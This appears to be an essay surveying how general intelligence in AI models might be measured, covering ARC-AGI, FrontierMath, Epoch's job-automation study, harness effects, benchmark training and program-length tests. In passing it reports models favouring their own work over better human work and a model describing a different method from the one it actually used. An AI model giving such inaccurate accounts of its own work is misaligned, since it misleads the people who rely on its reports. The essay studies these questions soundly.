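In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that measuring it on a single scale requires arbitrary choices beyond the weights. Someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, weight the types and add up the results. If one way of doing this gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that was about as plausible would give a very different figure.

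Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the human mind as a natural standard for intelligence. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea. We don't count this against human intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is similarly unfair to call a language model incompetent because its server is in a desert without power. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because even if scores on their puzzles correlate with wider abilities in people, they may not in machines.

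This is a strong argument against a precise universal scale, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The argument applies when each system is better at something. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A software company and a mathematics department could reasonably rank the two models in opposite orders.

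Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if machine intelligence has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, even very capable systems will sometimes fail at things that seem obvious to us. They conclude that neither such a failure nor a brilliant result on one type of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

### The argument over human-level intelligence

The *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks starts from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Philosophers and other readers argued about the commentary in 51 comments on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. One said the commentary's conclusion had been true for more than two years, and another answered, "No, of course not."

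One commenter objected that a big enough look-up table would satisfy the definition. The commenter used an analogy to answer the reply that we also judge other people by their behaviour. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but that glance would be poor evidence if the shopper knew that a large industry was making imitation fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built the model. The analogy is good, but it only weakens the evidence from behaviour, and we could still examine how the model works inside, as a shopper worried about imitations could cut the apple open.

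Another commenter wanted to compare models with a human who needs the same energy and space, and likened the present practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we had achieved flight. A third said that the statistician Gary Smith had asked models to draw a possum with some body parts labelled, and that they drew good possums but put the labels in nearly random places. Someone replied that developers had probably attached the vision components to finished language models, which is an engineering problem. Several of these people had different definitions in mind. The cannon complaint concerns efficiency, the imitation fruit complaint concerns what happens inside the system, and the possum complaint concerns success.

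Later in the year, the practical verdicts differed less than the definitions did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From a single request, Fable worked out how to control the lights and knob on a small keyboard that had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, says the plan would have impressed him if a team of his students had written it. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

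The weaknesses he found were mostly in taste. He had Fable rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't find any of them on its own.

### Exam questions and office work

Two tests connected with Epoch AI show how much the success view depends on the choice of tasks. One is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, while Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

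The other test uses Epoch's own work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed all of his tasks. Epoch then turned the idea into a regular study. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models received 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

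Hong (2026) repeated the study with newer models a month later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

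A score of 65% doesn't mean a model could take over 65% of the job. A research article with sound data but the wrong main finding may meet most of the marking criteria and still be unusable. The standard is also demanding, since it comes from specialists at a research group. Most well-educated adults would presumably fail some of these tasks too.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Mathematics problems with definite answers are easier to grade and to train on than tasks such as noticing that a web page is joyless.

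On the success view, both results count, and the difference between them shows how the model's success varies across environments. The first is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can prove theorems, and the second is more useful to an employer. Neither shows how well the model would do a job it hasn't been trained for.

### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is the best-known attempt to test that. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation looks for learning as efficient as a human's and rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work.

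In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and then a grid whose partner is missing. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and draw the missing grid cell by cell. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same, except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. This rule is easy to see, but each puzzle has a different one.

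ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder. Several rules may apply at once, or a small symbol may have a meaning that can only be inferred from the examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline, and a player scores 100% by finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

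ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for humans and hard for AI, so a low score on a new version is partly due to how the designers chose the tasks. The series measures the remaining gap between people and machines at a given time, and a system could improve greatly in other ways without raising its score.

### How well people do

ARC Prize's frequent claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks is true of people as a group. Two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They were not chosen at random. In an independent study, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the easier public puzzles and 64% on the harder ones, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Still, for 99% of the harder puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it.

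For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept a puzzle only if at least two members of the public had solved it. This is a low bar. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance, the probability that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 0.998$$

So people can collectively solve every task on a test even if they average 60% individually. A model that scores 85% on that test may do much better than the average person and still fall below the advertised human score of 100%.

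The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is more informative. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that proved too difficult. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical player's performance.

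### Scores and costs since 2020

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The cost was roughly $2,000 per puzzle, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026). ARC Prize (2025) said o3 marked the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorization.

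Scores on the second version rose faster. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, solved 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

Scores rose fastest on the third version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. The table gives results as of early December, from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's report.

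| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and automatic summaries of long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many reports used.

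Which column is fairer to the models depends on what we are measuring. A person playing the games remembers the thoughts behind their last move, so removing a model's earlier thoughts makes its comparison with people less equal. But the standard harness is the same for all developers, and ARC Prize believes that an AGI should be able to cope with it.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It still doesn't call Astra an AGI because, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

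An agent that takes few actions can still be expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000, while people received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for nearly $50,000 with its reasoning turned off and 62.7% for $26,000 with it at the maximum. Turning reasoning off probably raised the cost because careless play takes more moves.

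### Whether practice can buy the score

Chollet's original complaint about benchmarks was that developers can increase a system's skill at a task by training it on more data, and they can do this with ARC too. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a model that, while solving puzzles, correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data must have included ARC puzzles. It may not have included the private test, but developers can generate any number of similar puzzles and train on them.

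Some of the scores fit this suspicion. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 92.5% on the first two versions but 7.8% on the third. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%. If these models had become good at learning in general, we would expect them to do better on the games.

But the harness explains part of the drop. Zeng and colleagues' harness, which makes models write each game's rules as a program, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35% without changing its weights. Part of the gain came from rerunning the games with low scores and keeping the better result. The harness also tells the model to work like a physicist, which counts as built-in knowledge on Chollet's account. Still, a model that could only repeat practised solutions would not have gained so much from being able to test its theories.

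In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 ARC puzzles, without any text. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC's first version and 7% of those in its second. By Chollet's measure, such a network might be more intelligent than a far better solver that had read most of the internet, because it has far fewer priors and much less experience. But Chollet also warns against comparing the efficiency of learners at very different levels of skill, so his theory doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

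ARC Prize tries to make it harder for labs to raise their scores through preparation or spending. It keeps the test games secret, and Mike Knoop, another of its founders, rejected a plan in which labs would extract patterns from recordings of the public games and put them in the prompt. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it also announced a limit of $10,000 per test run, though the runs of Astra it reported cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

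Part of the scores probably comes from practice. Nobody outside the companies can say how much, because they don't know what the models trained on. But the skill being practised is learning the rules of unfamiliar games. If a model practises on thousands of games and then learns new ones faster than people do, it has acquired something close to what Chollet wanted to measure, though over a narrow scope. ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4, its planned test of invention, in early 2027.

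### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more drastic way of controlling what a model already knows, The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The proposal fits the learning view well because a cutoff date limits the model's experience, and the target is known to be reachable from that experience. The answer is also easy to check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun should bend starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc, and general relativity gives about twice as much. It also accounts for a known drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century. A model that got both numbers from a single theory would have done far more than recombine what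 was in the textbooks of 1911.

The test would be difficult to run properly. A single later footnote in a reprinted book could reveal the answer. The people who write the prompt also know the answer, and asking the model to "treat gravity as the curvature of space and time" would give it the hardest step. Much less text is also available for training. Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on historical documents, includes one whose knowledge ends in 1913. It trained on about 80 billion tokens, whereas large modern models train on trillions. If a model failed the test, we would not know whether it was unable to form new ideas or had trained on too little text.

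Success would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but failure would be only weak evidence against it, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. The test could therefore show that a model is exceptional, but it couldn't show whether one is as intelligent as an ordinary person.

### Adding digits

Tests for the program view are less developed. The simplest is to make problems longer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but failed almost completely with longer ones. In 2024 and 2025, Yuntian Deng tested models on multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits, while o1 did reasonably well up to nine and o3-mini up to about 13.

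It is tempting to conclude that none of these models had a general method, but a person who follows the right method also makes slips. If a clerk multiplying two $n$-digit numbers gets each of the $n^2$ single-digit products right with probability $p$, and we ignore the additions, the chance of a perfect answer is

$$p^{\,n^2}$$

With $p = 0.999$, that is 90% for 10-digit numbers, 41% for 30-digit numbers and less than one in 20,000 for 100-digit numbers, even though the instructions are the same for every length. The shape of the decline is therefore more informative than the decline itself, because a table is perfectly accurate up to its largest entries and then fails at once, while a sound method with occasional errors declines along a predictable curve.

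Sinha and colleagues separated slips from ignorance in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many words, then a long series of words, and asked for the running total. The models needed no knowledge and no plan, only the ability to keep going. With constant accuracy per step, the number of steps a model can manage before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

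$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A barely noticeable improvement on short problems can therefore make a model ten times as persistent on long ones. Real models did worse than the formula predicts, because seeing their own mistakes made them more likely to make others. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps.

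A longer problem can also test something other than the method, such as how much a model can write. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Accuracy fell to zero once there were enough discs, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Critics pointed out that 15 discs require 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write, and that the models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution.

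The newest published results concern finding things in long texts. In one of OpenAI's tests, a very long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that when the maximum length doubled from about half a million tokens to about a million, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.5% to 73.8%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 100% to 96.3%. Astra is much more reliable, but a defender of the program view would give this little weight because the task is closer to looking up an entry than to multiplying.

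A model that can run code can multiply numbers of any length without slips by writing a multiplication program and having a computer run it. The exam then shows that the model can produce a general program, which impresses a defender of the learning view more. It doesn't show whether the model's weights contain such a program.

### Asking for the shortest program

Other tests require a program as the answer. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Yoran and colleagues gave models a sequence of data and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The score is the length of the program divided by the length of the data. For example, the first 1,000 square numbers, separated by spaces, take 6,542 characters. A 36-character Python program prints them and scores about 0.006. A program that stores the whole list and prints it scores slightly more than 1.

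With this design, the number of sequences is unlimited, a computer can check the answers, and a memorized program doesn't help with data nobody has seen. GPT-4o and the largest version of Llama 3.1 did poorly on real data (recordings, texts and DNA) and on sequences from randomly generated programs. Yoran and colleagues then trained smaller models on the random programs. These models beat earlier methods on sequences of the same kind, but the improvement hardly carried over to real data, so here too training produced skill at a narrow task.

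*SuperARC* (2025), by Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, also has models continue sequences and write programs for them. It gives less credit for a program that just prints the sequence, a common way for a model to be correct without finding any pattern. Newer versions of a model did not always do better than older ones. The top performer was a method based on the researchers' own theory of complexity, which also underlies the test, so its result is less surprising.

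These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which have since written working programs for unfamiliar games. Case and Danger describe a more recent system, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network and tackles ARC puzzles by searching for the programs that best compress the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in 30 seconds of computing that cost $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

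A short program is a sign that somebody found a pattern, but its length doesn't show who found it or how. A model might recognize at once that a sequence consists of squares, or try a million programs until one fits, and it would score 0.006 either way. We also can't know how far an answer is from the best one, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program.

### What inspection adds

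A solver can also reach the right answer by the wrong rule. In a 2025 study of simpler ARC-like puzzles, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as draw the grid. When the puzzles came as text, the best models drew about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people's did. When the puzzles came as pictures, models sometimes stated a good rule but drew the wrong grid. Judging by grids alone would therefore overstate the models' ability on text and understate it on pictures. But the study relied on the rules the models stated, and a model can describe a different method from the one it used, as Claude did when it explained how it adds.

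Inspecting the computation avoids this problem. If we know that a program rounds two numbers and then corrects the last digit, we can say which sums it will get wrong before anyone tests them, whereas a score covers only the problems in the exam. Inspection can also show whether two correct answers came from the same mechanism, and whether a mechanism works for numbers of any length or only up to a fixed width. This is easy for AlexNot, because anyone can read the programs it finds, but we can inspect only parts of the computation in the models at the top of the ARC tables.

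Even complete access to a model would not give us a scale, because defenders of the program view haven't agreed on what to count. If they counted mechanisms, the total would depend on how finely they divided the model's weights, and two mechanisms may share most of their parts. Choi's density can be calculated for a multiplication table, but it ranks a program that copies its input above one that multiplies. Rewarding short programs would penalize a mind that stores answers to save time. Testing how well people can predict a model's answers from an explanation of its workings would measure the quality of the explanation, and even a pocket calculator would get a perfect score.

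The success and learning views also rely on arbitrary weightings, but their supporters can agree that giving more correct answers, or learning from fewer examples, is better. Supporters of the program view have no similar agreement about which programs are better. Suppose one model multiplies using a single procedure that works for numbers of any length, while another uses a hundred overlapping rules of thumb that also help it read maps and date journal articles. An engineer who had studied every parameter in both models could explain exactly what each would do with any input and still not know which deserved the higher score.
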